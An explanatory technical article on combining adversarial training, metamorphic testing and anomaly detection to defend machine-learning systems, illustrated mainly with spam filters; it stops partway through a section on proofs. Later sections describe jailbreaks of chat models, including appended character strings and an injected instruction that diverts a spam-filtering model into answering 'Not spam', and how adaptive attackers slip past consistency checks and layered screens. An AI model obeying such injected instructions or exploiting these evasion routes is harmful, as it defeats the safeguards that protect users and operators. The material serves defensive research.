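# Adversarial training, metamorphic testing and anomaly detection as combined defences for AI systems

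## The four techniques and the attacks they are meant to stop

Machine-learning systems learn patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. They do well on inputs that resemble those examples but can fail badly on others. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a classifier that has learned to tell cats from dogs and is then given a picture of a fish. That failure is easy to predict, but people cannot always guess which inputs will look different to a model, and an attacker can search for them. An *adversarial example* is an input designed to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output.

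Developers commonly respond to attacks in four ways. They train the model on attacked inputs (adversarial training), add altered examples to the training data (data augmentation), check whether related inputs get consistent outputs (metamorphic testing), and screen inputs and outputs for anything unusual (anomaly detection). These techniques act at different stages and fail in different ways, which is the basic reason to combine them.

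Spam detectors were among the first machine-learning tools used in computer security, and so among the first to be attacked, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020). Early filters used naive Bayes, a method that scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail, then adds up the scores of the words in a message. This worked well at first. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spammers then learned to pad their messages with innocent words and break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. Developers changed the filters to catch these tricks, and the spammers found new ones.

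If a message scores 6 and the filter blocks anything above 2, the sender has to lower the score by at least 4 points, and can change any words that achieve this. Dalvi and colleagues model the sender as someone who looks for the changes that close the gap with the least loss, and who gives up if that loss exceeds the value of a successful delivery. A sender might give up, for example, if the changes needed to get an advert past the filter would stop it from working as an advert.

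Newer filters have the same weakness. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) reviews two decades of such attacks. In one early study, adding a fairly small number of words got about half of the blocked spam through. In a later one, small changes to individual characters cut the accuracy of deep-learning classifiers on a standard email collection from 99% to 40%.

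### What the attacker can reach

No defence can stop every possible attack, so any claim about a defence needs a *threat model*, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one nobody can design an experiment that could show that the defence fails.

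The spammer's goal is to get spam labelled as legitimate; the opposite error does not help them. An attacker's knowledge ranges from *white-box* access, where they know everything about the model, to *black-box* access, where they can at most send inputs and look at the results. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) describes an attacker's capabilities using $N(x)$, the set of all inputs the attacker can reach from a starting input $x$, including $x$ itself. For a spam message, $N(x)$ might be "$x$ with up to twenty extra words" or "every rewording of $x$ that still carries the link and the sales pitch". The second set is vastly larger, and a filter that withstands attacks from the first may fail on it.

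In image research, the usual choice of $N(x)$ is a small ball around the original picture. One popular version contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount $\epsilon$. Researchers call attacks within such a ball $\ell_p$-bounded, after the family of distances used to measure the change. The ball is convenient because anyone can check whether an attack falls inside it. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack from outside the stated set does not count as breaking the defence, though it may well show that the defence is of limited use.

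Real attackers rarely work inside such a ball. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attackers by how much freedom they have. The most constrained must leave the input indistinguishable from the original. Others may change it visibly as long as the content survives, submit anything that would not strike a person as suspicious, or submit anything that carries a required payload, as a spammer does when delivering an advert. The least constrained may submit any input.

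This is also why the broad definition of an adversarial example is better. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), describes adversarial examples as similar to an original sample by some measure of distance. Gilmer and colleagues' broader definition requires only that an attacker built the input to cause a mistake. It fits attacks such as spam, where similarity to an original doesn't matter because recipients don't compare the email with an earlier version.

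### Visible attacks and unforeseen attacks

An attack is *perceptible* if a person would notice its changes, and *unforeseen* if it falls outside the threat model that a defence was built or trained for. The two are often confused, but only the second depends on the particular defence. An attack can therefore stop being unforeseen when a developer adds it to the training set, even though the attack itself has not changed.

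All four pairings occur in email. Words broken up with punctuation are perceptible, and they were also foreseen once developers had modified their filters to catch them. Image spam, which puts the pitch inside a picture, is also perceptible. According to *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016), filters once analysed only the header and the body because spam was mostly text. Image spam was unforeseen when those filters were built.

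Hidden text in an email can be an example of either of the other two. *Too salty to handle*, from Cisco's security research group Talos, documents widespread use of styling code to hide irrelevant text in malicious emails, so that the filter reads it but the recipient never sees it. Such an attack is imperceptible, and it is foreseen if the filter looks for hidden text but unforeseen if the filter's designers assumed that the text in the file is the text on the screen.

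Evidence that a defence stops visible attacks is therefore weak evidence that it stops attacks nobody planned for, and the reverse is also true. Dai and colleagues trace the term "unforeseen attack" to work from 2019 and note that later authors used it for any attack missing from training. That includes attacks weaker than the ones the model trained on, which are a much easier test. Dai and colleagues reserve the term for attackers strictly stronger than those assumed in training.

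### What each technique does

*Adversarial training* means training a model on attacked inputs paired with the correct outputs. For the spam filter, a developer takes a known spam message, searches $N(x)$ for a variant that the current filter scores as legitimate, labels that variant "spam", trains the filter on it, and repeats the process as the filter changes. All of this happens before release. NIST counts adversarial training among the most promising defences against adversarial examples, but it tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, which for an email user could mean more real mail in the junk folder. Its effectiveness also depends on the developer's choice of $N(x)$. If the search covers only extra words, the filter isn't trained on pictures, and experiments are needed to find out whether training on extra words helps against them.

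*Data augmentation* also acts during training, and people often group the two together. The developer adds altered or generated examples without necessarily searching for the worst ones, such as copies of old spam with random typos or new spam written by a language model. This takes few resources, and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) suggests that it can supply inputs that would be hard or impossible to collect naturally. Its weakness is that a filter trained on ten thousand random typos has probably still not seen the three that a determined spammer would pick.

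*Metamorphic testing* helps with a different problem, which is that testers often don't know the right answer. For example, few people can tell offhand whether a program that computes sines to a hundred digits has given the right value for sin(1.234). But sin(π − x) = sin x for every x, so a tester can run the program on 1.234 and again on π − 1.234, and if the two results differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault. The identity is a *metamorphic relation*, a rule for how the output should change or stay the same when the input changes in a given way. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method with ordinary programs, including one that finds the shortest route between two points on a map where every road runs both ways. Checking that a route is the shortest may be impractical, but the program should find a route of the same length when the two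 points are swapped.

For a classifier, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, offer the pair "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent". A program that sorts reviews into positive, neutral and negative should give both the same label, or $f(x_1) = f(x_2)$. The tester picks a source input, transforms it, runs the system on both versions and checks the relation, and at no point does anyone have to mark an answer as correct. Relations can have a direction as well. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) uses the form

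$$f(\phi(x)) \ge f(x) - \epsilon$$

where $\phi$ might add ten years to a patient's age, $f$ is the predicted risk and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance: making the patient older should not make the prediction noticeably rosier. For the spam filter, adding a link to a known fraud site should not lower the spam score.

If a relation is sound, a violation shows that at least one of the outputs is wrong, though it may not show which. A satisfied relation shows much less, because a filter that labels every message "legitimate" passes every test of the form "this edit should not change the label". For this reason, *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* pairs edits that should not change the answer with edits that alter a condition on which the answer depends. Testing also does not repair the failures it finds, so somebody has to act on them. Metamorphic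 testing mostly takes place before release, but Chen and colleagues meant it for software in use too. A *runtime consistency check* applies a relation to live inputs and treats unstable outputs as a sign of attack.

*Anomaly detection* works on live traffic. A detector scores how unusual or suspect an input, an output or an internal state of the model is, and flags anything that passes a threshold. One input signal is hidden text, which Cisco Talos finds far more often in spam and other malicious mail than in legitimate mail. Talos recommends detecting it and stripping it out before the message reaches the main filter. On the output side, an operator might look for a burst of messages that all score just under the blocking threshold. The model's own confidence is an obvious output signal, but not a very good one. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) cites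 research showing that a complex model's prediction probabilities do not fully represent its uncertainty, and so cannot guarantee a warning before the model fails.

Some legitimate newsletters contain hidden text and some spam looks ordinary, so an anomaly detector can flag harmless messages and miss hostile ones. A detector's *false positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, and when the rate is high, the people reading the alerts stop paying attention. A flag also doesn't supply the right answer, so something else has to decide what happens to the message. A more worrying problem for stopping unforeseen attacks is detecting new kinds of anomaly, which Hendrycks and colleagues identify as the central difficulty. When they wrote, detectors for large-scale images still could not reliably flag plain random noise that was new to the detector.

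### Coverage, worst cases and attackers who adapt

People who evaluate these techniques use the word *coverage* for at least three things, including the range of attack types and the range of attack strengths. Hotoğlu and colleagues covered several types when they attacked six spam filters by altering characters, words and whole sentences, and by using AI-written emails. They also varied the strength within some types, for instance by changing from 10% to 50% of the characters in a chosen word, since a filter can do well at 10% and still fail at 50%.

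The remaining meaning comes from software testing, where coverage is the share of a system's behaviour that the tests exercise. For ordinary programs, engineers count the statements or branches that ran at least once. Mohseni and colleagues describe attempts to apply this to neural networks by counting the artificial neurons that the tests activate, and they judge complete testing infeasible for inputs as rich as images and video. A test suite could in principle activate every neuron in a spam filter without including any attacks. It therefore helps to know what total a defence's "high coverage" is measured against.

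Averages cause a similar confusion. Suppose an attacker can reach 1,000 variants of some message, and the filter catches 990 of them. Pick a variant at random and the filter is 99% effective. An attacker who can find one of the other ten will simply send that one, every time, and for this attacker the filter is 0% effective on this message. If $L$ is a penalty for wrong outputs and $y$ is the correct label, the two quantities are

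$$\text{average: } \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{x' \in N(x)}\, L(f(x'),y) \qquad \text{worst case: } \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{x' \in N(x)} L(f(x'),y)$$

The left-hand formula averages over the variants of each message, and data augmentation with random changes reduces something close to this average. The right-hand formula takes only the most damaging variant of each message, and adversarial training is meant to reduce this worst case.

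Random testing is a poor guide to the worst case. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. The exact maximum usually can't be computed either, because $N(x)$ is too big to search. Experimenters therefore report worst-case robustness as the worst result their particular attack could find, and a better attack can only make that result worse.

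Much depends on whether the attacker takes the defence into account. A *fixed* attack is chosen without regard to the defence, while an *adaptive attacker* knows the defence and designs the attack against it. Gilmer and colleagues explain the difference by who moves first. If the attacker must commit first, the defender can collect samples of the attack and train on them, or learn to detect their statistical patterns. If the attack depends on the defender's current model, there is no stable set of attacks to collect. They cite a group of detection methods that failed in this way once other researchers designed attacks against them.

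For this reason the *attack success rate*, meaning the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of attacker produced it. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". They follow a rule from cryptography, which is to assume that the enemy knows how the system works and to keep secret only small things that are easy to replace, like a key. Real spammers don't have the filter's source code, but they can still partly adapt to the filter. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes attackers who watch which of their messages get through and use that to refine the next batch.

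### The 2021 call for broader attacks

For years, most research on adversarial robustness studied small, bounded changes to images, with the bound known in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues urged work on perceptible attacks and on attacks whose specification is not known beforehand. Their paper is a research agenda, so it supports this with concrete reasons rather than measurements. Malware does not need to look almost identical to a harmless program to get past a detector. A system that detects copyrighted images cannot count on uploaders to make only tiny pixel changes, because they can rotate an image or distort it in a way that nobody has tried before.

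Gilmer and colleagues had made much the same complaint three years earlier, using the example of someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match. The stream has to get past an automated matching system, but the viewers are on the attacker's side. They will put up with odd cropping, or a camera pointed at a television, as long as they can follow the fight, so the attacker doesn't need to hide the changes from them.

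The field reports that NIST collects are consistent with this. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification by people who wore masks, held up images or videos of others, or used deepfakes. In a separate study of a commercial phishing-page detector, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 cases that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none of these changes resembled the optimised attacks in the research literature. The study cannot rule out cleverer attacks that went unnoticed, because a page that fooled the detector completely would not have been marked as uncertain.

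Carlini and colleagues admit that the $\ell_p$ setting is highly limited, but defend it as a useful first hurdle, arguing that a model that fails there will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. That seems right, but a model that passes may still fail on the rotated image or the boxing stream.

Hendrycks and colleagues also set a different goal for each of the two neglected groups of attacks. Systems should *handle* diverse perceptible attacks, meaning they should still get the answer right, and *detect* unforeseen ones. Detection is the more modest goal, and probably the realistic one for a spam filter. If a message uses a new trick, setting it aside for a closer look is already a good result.

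## How the techniques are joined into one defence

A spam filter that recognises familiar tricks and sets strange messages aside needs two techniques, one that acts during training and one that acts on live mail. Developers can join techniques by retraining a model on the tests it fails, by training it to give attacks low confidence scores so that a threshold can reject them, by checking whether its outputs stay stable when the input changes slightly, or by adding separate filters around it. Any of these methods can start from an adversarially trained model, and the details of that training affect how well the rest of the defence works.

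### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in N(x)} L(f_\theta(x'),y)\Big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $L$, as before, for the penalty for a wrong output. The inner maximum is the penalty for the attacker's most damaging variant of $x$. For the outer minimum, the developer chooses parameters that keep this penalty small. If the developer gets the expression close to zero, the model resists nearly every attack inside $N(x)$, however the attacker finds it. The expression does not cover attacks outside $N(x)$.

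For images, the usual way to find the inner maximum is *projected gradient descent*. The gradient of the penalty shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would hurt the model more. Each step moves every pixel a little in the harmful direction and then pulls back any pixel that has gone too far:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{N(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t),y))\big)$$

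where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_{N(x)}$ is the pulling back. Mądry and colleagues worked with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They let each pixel change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and took seven steps of size 2 from a random starting point. A pixel that began at 100 could end anywhere from 92 to 108, and if a step took it to 109, the projection put it back at 108. The developer then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the penalty on the attacked image, paired with its correct label, and moves on to the next batch, where the search starts afresh against the changed model.

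The search may stop at a local peak and miss a higher one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of a few images. The peaks it reached were far apart but almost equally high, and they conjectured that other attacks using gradients would not find much higher ones. However, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a model that classified 51% of images correctly under a 50-step gradient search, but only 42% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

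Searching with one large step instead of seven small ones takes a fraction of the time but can fail much more badly, because the model may learn to resist only that one step. In the same 2025 experiments, a model trained on the plain one-step attack kept 85% accuracy on clean images but scored 0% under AutoAttack. A developer who tested it only with the one-step attack might never notice this weakness.

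Proper searches take a lot of computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with a ten-step search takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Their best CIFAR-10 model needed more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations and 300 million synthetic images to reach 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. They project that accuracy would level off near 90% even with far more computing power. Human accuracy levels off at about the same point, because roughly one in ten of the attacked images no longer shows what its label says.

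Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Mądry and colleagues' network classified 95.2% of clean images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Even the adversarially trained version was only 45.8% accurate under a 20-step attack. The loss of 7.9 percentage points on clean images is typical. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image models with ordinary ones. For the same dataset and attack size, the average loss was 7.6 points against a model of the same or similar design, and the averages across four benchmarks ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points. Adversarial training may fail entirely on very small networks. Some of those that Mądry and colleagues trained predicted the same class for every image.

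The developer of a spam filter can't use this search directly, because words don't come in steps of 2 out of 255. The developer has to search over edits instead, with the same objective, for example by trying many insertions and keeping whichever lowers the spam score most. For large language models, the computation that retraining requires is a further obstacle. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) considered it infeasible, so in *SmoothLLM* they looked for a defence that leaves the model as it is.

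### When one defence undoes another

Techniques that act at different stages can still interfere with each other. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) tested the rule of thumb that they can't. On eight pairs of defences for which earlier work had settled the answer, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 40%, which is worse than chance, and on 30 new pairs it scored 36%. The paper's own method also considers whether the later defence overwrites changes made by the earlier one, or removes a weakness that the earlier one depends on. It scored 90% and 86% on the same two sets.

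Developers can watermark a model to prove ownership by planting a hidden pattern in the training data that makes the model respond in a recognisable way. This defence depends on a weakness, the model's sensitivity to such patterns. Adversarial training reduces that sensitivity, so the watermark fades. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, tried relaxing the settings of conflicting defences and found no compromise at which both worked well.

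This research mostly concerns ownership, privacy and fairness, so it doesn't settle how attack detectors interact with adversarial training. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, argues more generally that layering methods designed in isolation tends to produce bad interactions. For instance, adversarial training can widen the gap in accuracy between classes. In a spam filter, this might mean that one kind of newsletter loses far more readers than another. Cresswell deliberately collects harmful interactions and leaves out helpful ones, so the paper shows that conflicts are common but not that most combinations conflict.

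### Test and retrain

The simplest combination turns failed tests into training data. *Enhancing Deep Learning Model Robustness through Metamorphic Re-Training* (2024) sets out the loop for image classifiers:

1. Apply each metamorphic relation to a batch of test images and compare the model's outputs with what the relation requires.
2. Separate the relations that the model fails from those it passes.
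3. Retrain the model on data altered according to the chosen relations.
4. Measure its performance again and rerun the tests.
5. Stop after a fixed number of rounds, or once performance crosses a set level.

For text, *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* (2026) uses changes such as replacing a word with a synonym or misspelling "service" as "servce". A spam-filter developer can take a known spam message, misspell a few words and run it through the filter. If it passes, the developer has a failed test and a new training example, which needs no manual labelling because the relation keeps the label "spam". *MTTM* (2023) applies this approach to software that moderates text, including malicious advertisements, with eleven relations drawn from a study of 2,000 real messages.

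Retraining on metamorphic relations should extend coverage to whatever tricks the relations describe. These tricks can be highly visible, since a relation taken from real spam may include edits that no search over tiny changes would try. The relations have to be sound, though. Swapping "good" for "excellent" shouldn't change a label of positive, neutral or negative, but it might well change a star rating, and retraining on a relation that assumes the rating stays the same would teach the model an error.

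The loop also assumes, less obviously, that the altered examples resemble the ones an attacker would pick. *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) found that using data augmentation to make an image model insensitive to certain transformations did not improve its robustness, but training on attacks built to survive those transformations did. This suggests that the loop should search each relation for the most damaging altered example instead of using a random one. That amounts to adversarial training with the metamorphic relations defining $N(x)$.

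Repeated retraining can also overwrite earlier gains. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) studied ordinary adversarial examples alongside invariance-based ones, which are inputs altered so that the right answer changes but the model's output does not. Training on both at once gave fairly high robustness to both, and the paper advises against training on one after the other. A spam filter retrained this month to ignore misspellings may therefore lose some of what it learned last month about padding, unless the developer keeps the old failures in the training data. The filter also needs examples where a small edit should change the verdict, or it may learn to ignore edits that matter.

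### Train and reject

A developer who settles for detecting attacks can train the model to have low confidence on attacked inputs, as confidence-calibrated adversarial training does, and reject any input on which the model's confidence is below a threshold.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, divide the work between two models. A classifier, which they leave unchanged, gives the answer. A verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and then trains on images that an attack search has built to fool the classifier and confuse the verifier at the same time. The verifier learns to give these images their original labels. When a live input $x$ arrives and the classifier chooses the class $\hat{y}$, the system computes

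$$A(x) = 1 - p_{\text{verifier}}(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

A score near 1 means the verifier gives almost no support to the classifier's answer. Vashagh and Razavi-Far use only clean images to set the threshold for each class, so that 95% of those images score below it. The system therefore rejects about 5% of harmless inputs.

Since setting the threshold takes no examples of attacks, this design might catch attacks that nobody trained for. That assumes the verifier will also reject unfamiliar attacks, and the results are mixed. The tests used attackers who knew the detector. On CIFAR-10, 57% of the attacks that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier, and two search methods not used in training did no better. But all of these attacks were made under the same limit on the change to each pixel. When the limit was on the overall size of the change instead, 96% got through. On one of the three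 datasets, a smaller share got through under the new limit (38%) than under the familiar one (51%).

Adversarial training lowers accuracy in this design too. The verifier classifies 86% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93% for the classifier. If the verifier's confidence in a correct answer is low enough, the system rejects a harmless input, so some of the lost accuracy appears as false positives.

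In another version of train and reject, adversarial training clearly helps the detector. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, study a detector based on the *margin*, the top class's lead over the runner-up. If a classifier's scores can change only slowly as the input changes, a small attack that flips the answer can only just cross the decision boundary. The new answer therefore has a small margin, and a detector that rejects every small margin will catch it. However, many clean images also have small margins, and on one ordinary CIFAR-10 network the detector rejected 93.6% of them. Adversarial training, which moves clean images further from the boundary, cut this to 32.2% while the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. This is a big improvement, but the detector still rejects too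 many clean images for practical use.

Zhang and colleagues make no claim about attacks larger than the stated size. They let the operator decide what happens after a rejection, and suggest human review for content moderation, a second proof of identity for face recognition and a safe stop for a self-driving car.

Developers can also train only the detector on attacks, as *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) proposes. In *Shapes are not enough* (2026), a separate detector cut the share of successful attacks to between 5% and 8%, lower than adversarial training did, but it required an extra model run for every input. However, those attacks came from other training runs, so none targeted the detector they were tested against.

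### Runtime consistency checks

To test whether an answer to a live input is stable, *Feature Squeezing* (2017) compares the model's predictions for an image before and after simplifying it. Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, use the mirror image. A cat is still a cat when flipped, so the probabilities $F(x)$ for the original and $F(t(x))$ for the flipped version should be close. The system rejects the image if

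$$D_{KL}\big(F(x)\,\|\,F(t(x))\big) > \tau$$

where $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are and $\tau$ is the threshold.

This works only if attacks are less stable than ordinary inputs. There is decent reason to expect this, at least for optimised attacks, because they rely on a precise combination of changes to push an input over a boundary, and further disturbance is likely to spoil that combination. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) states the assumption explicitly for random noise: if the attack is not robust to noise, adding noise partly undoes it and moves the scores back towards the true class.

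Robey and colleagues' SmoothLLM applies the idea to chat models to defend against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to produce forbidden output. Some jailbreaks attach a string of odd characters to a request, and they found that randomly changing 10% of that string could bring the attack success rate below 1%. SmoothLLM makes $N$ copies of the prompt, changes a percentage of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. An automatic judge marks each reply as objectionable or not, and the system returns a random reply from the majority.

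If each altered copy independently has a chance $\alpha$ of defeating the attack, the vote defeats it with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With five copies and $\alpha = 0.8$, this comes to 94%. With $\alpha = 0.3$, it is 16%, which is worse than using a single copy. Voting therefore improves the defence only when the alterations usually break the attack, and weakens it otherwise.

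To calculate $\alpha$, Robey and colleagues assume that an attack fails once at least $k$ characters change, and never fails before that. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that real attacks do not follow this rule exactly, and replaced it with one that leaves a small probability of success after $k$ changes. The new rule needs measurements for each type of attack, and the paper tested it only on models with 7 billion parameters.

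SmoothLLM also depends on a judge that can recognise a bad reply, which doesn't work for every attack. Suppose a language model is filtering spam, and a lottery scam contains an instruction that diverts the model to judging some other, harmless text. The model replies "Not spam", which contains nothing objectionable. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use this example in *JailGuard* to argue for measuring disagreement between replies instead.

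The system in *JailGuard* makes several variants of the input, gets a reply to each, and converts the replies into vectors to calculate how similar they are. For each reply, it builds a profile of that reply's similarity to the others. If any two profiles differ by more than a threshold, it flags the input. In three demonstration attacks, the differences were 1.12, 0.22 and 0.05, against thresholds of 0.02 for text and 0.025 for images. The system doesn't need a description of harmful replies. But its alterations and thresholds were chosen through experiments with 15 known attack methods, and *JailGuard* warns that the system may not perform as well on unseen ones.

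Consistency checks should therefore add coverage against fragile attacks, including some that nobody foresaw. They are much less promising against attacks that work through meaning. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) notes that changing characters works well against odd strings but only moderately against jailbreaks written in ordinary language, and also makes normal replies worse. It therefore proposes changes that preserve meaning. *AEGIS* (2026) finds a similar weakness in image detectors that rely on instability, which can miss manipulations that fit the scene. Image spam would presumably pass too, since a slight crop doesn't change the meaning of a sales pitch.

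An attacker who knows about the check can search for an attack that still works after the alterations. When Bahat and colleagues tried this against their own detector, the attacker had to distort the image visibly. This helps where attacks must stay hidden, but spammers don't need to hide their changes.

Combining the techniques might also make one of them less effective. Training for invariance teaches a model to give the same answer when an input changes slightly, while a consistency check looks for a changed answer. If the training also makes the model's answers to attacked inputs stable, the check will miss more of those inputs. In the only direct test here, Bahat and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one trained with flipped images and one without, and found no meaningful difference in how well the flip check caught errors. They suggest that a classifier can learn to recognise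 cats facing either way without learning to give the same answer for a particular photograph and its mirror image.

But that was mild augmentation, and adversarial training pushes much harder for stability. It could also make the model's outputs on clean inputs more stable, which would reduce false alarms and let the operator set a stricter threshold. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, reports that combining feature squeezing with adversarial training improved robustness, but this concerns the accuracy of the model's answers more than the detection of attacks. The conflict remains a hypothesis for strong invariance training.

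### Layered screening

The last design puts separate filters around the model. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies on language-model security, sorts detectors by whether they examine the input, the output or the model's internal state. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for example, screen both users' inputs and the model's outputs.

In a *veto* arrangement, every layer checks every message and any layer can block it. The system therefore catches every attack that any layer catches, but it also blocks every harmless message that any layer wrongly blocks. In a *cascade*, a first check that uses little compute screens every message and sends only the suspicious ones to a second check, which uses more compute and makes the decision. Suppose the first check uses 1 unit of compute per message, the second uses 100, and the first escalates 3% of 10,000 messages. The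 cascade uses 40,000 units, while running the second check on everything would use a million. The second check can also release harmless messages that the first one flagged. But an attack that gets past the first check never reaches the second.

The design assumes that its layers check different evidence, so each should catch attacks that the others miss. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 10% still get through. The diverted spam filter is an example of shared misses. A layer that checks the message for harmful content and another that checks the reply could both let the attack through, because neither text contains any harmful content.

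The order of the layers also matters. For instance, an anomaly detector that uses hidden text as a warning sign has to run before any step that strips such text out. Layers that rewrite the input or add instructions to it can directly worsen the model's replies. Hong and colleagues tested nine defences and found that they could reduce harmful outputs while making the model worse at ordinary tasks. In some cases, a defence turned a safe reply into a harmful one.

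### A spam filter through every stage

The following example uses invented numbers to show how the techniques work together. A filter receives 9,000 legitimate messages and 1,000 spam messages. The spam consists of 700 plain messages, 150 padded with innocent words, 80 with misspellings, 40 with odd strings tuned to evade the filter, and 30 that put their pitch in an image. Each row of the table adds one stage to those above it.

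| Stage | Plain (700) | Padded (150) | Misspelled (80) | Tuned (40) | Picture (30) | Spam caught | Spam missed | Legitimate blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 690 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 740 | 260 | 18 |
| Adversarial training on padding | 685 | 120 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 830 | 170 | 45 |
| Test and retrain on misspellings | 685 | 115 | 68 | 5 | 0 | 873 | 127 | 50 |
| Reject uncertain messages | 690 | 130 | 72 | 10 | 3 | 905 | 95 | 95 |
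| Runtime consistency check | 690 | 130 | 72 | 34 | 3 | 929 | 71 | 115 |
| Screen for messages with no text | 690 | 130 | 72 | 34 | 26 | 952 | 48 | 145 |

Adversarial training makes the biggest difference here, catching 90 more spam messages but also blocking 27 more legitimate ones. It does almost nothing about misspellings, because the developer searched only for padding. Retraining on misspellings fixes most of that and offers a better trade-off, catching 43 more spam messages while blocking only 5 more legitimate ones. However, the retrained filter catches 5 fewer padded messages, a small example of the overwriting problem.

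The rejection threshold in this example holds an extra 0.5% of legitimate mail, or 45 messages. At the 5% that Vashagh and Razavi-Far used for images, it would hold about 450. The consistency check catches 24 of the tuned messages but none of the picture spam, so the operator adds a screen for emails that contain a picture but no text. That screen catches 23 more spam messages but also blocks 30 legitimate ones, mostly party invitations and shop newsletters.

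By the end, missed spam has fallen from 260 to 48, and wrongly blocked mail has risen from 18 to 145. A cascade can reduce the number of wrongly blocked messages. The last three stages together flag 79 spam messages and 95 legitimate ones that the retrained filter would have let through. Suppose the operator sends these 174 messages to a slower, better model, which releases 80 of the legitimate messages and, by mistake, 4 of the spam. The system then catches 948 spam messages and wrongly blocks 65 legitimate ones, with fewer than 2% of all messages sent to the slower model.

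These results assume a fixed mix of spam. Suppose the senders of the 150 padded messages notice that padding has stopped working and switch to pictures with a paragraph of harmless text underneath. The screen for messages with no text lets them through because they contain text. If the rejection threshold catches one in ten, as it did with the earlier pictures, the veto version of the system catches 15 of these messages, down from 130 of the padded ones. Missed spam rises from 48 to 163, close to the level after adversarial training alone, and the filter still blocks the same 145 legitimate messages.

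## What can be proved about coverage and about adding layers

The spammers in this example beat the filter by switching to an attack its developer had never searched for. Experiments can measure how much such a switch weakens a defence, but only for attacks that somebody thought to try. A proof can cover every attack in a stated set, including ones nobody has invented yet, as long as its assumptions hold. Researchers have proved a limit on the extra damage an unforeseen attacker can do, a close link between detecting attacks and classifying them correctly, and a formula for how often two layers miss the same attack.

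### When the attacker can do more than the developer assumed

Dai and colleagues start from two threat models, the *source* $S$ that the developer trains against and the *target* $T$ that the attacker uses. The attacker is unforeseen if $S(x) \subset T(x)$ for almost every input $x$, meaning the attacker can do everything the developer trained for and more. For the spam filter, $S(x)$ might be "$x$ with up to twenty extra words", and $T(x)$ might add "or $x$ with its text moved into a picture".

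Let $R_N(f)$ be the worst-case penalty from the first section, for a model $f$ and a threat model $N$. Let $S$ be the threat model the developer assumed in training, and $T$ the one that describes the actual attacker. If the attacker is weaker than assumed, so that $T \subseteq S$, a good result in training carries over, because the maximum over a smaller set can't be larger. If the attacker also has options the developer didn't foresee, so that $S \subseteq T$, then $R_T(f) \ge R_S(f)$, and the developer needs to know how large the gap can be.

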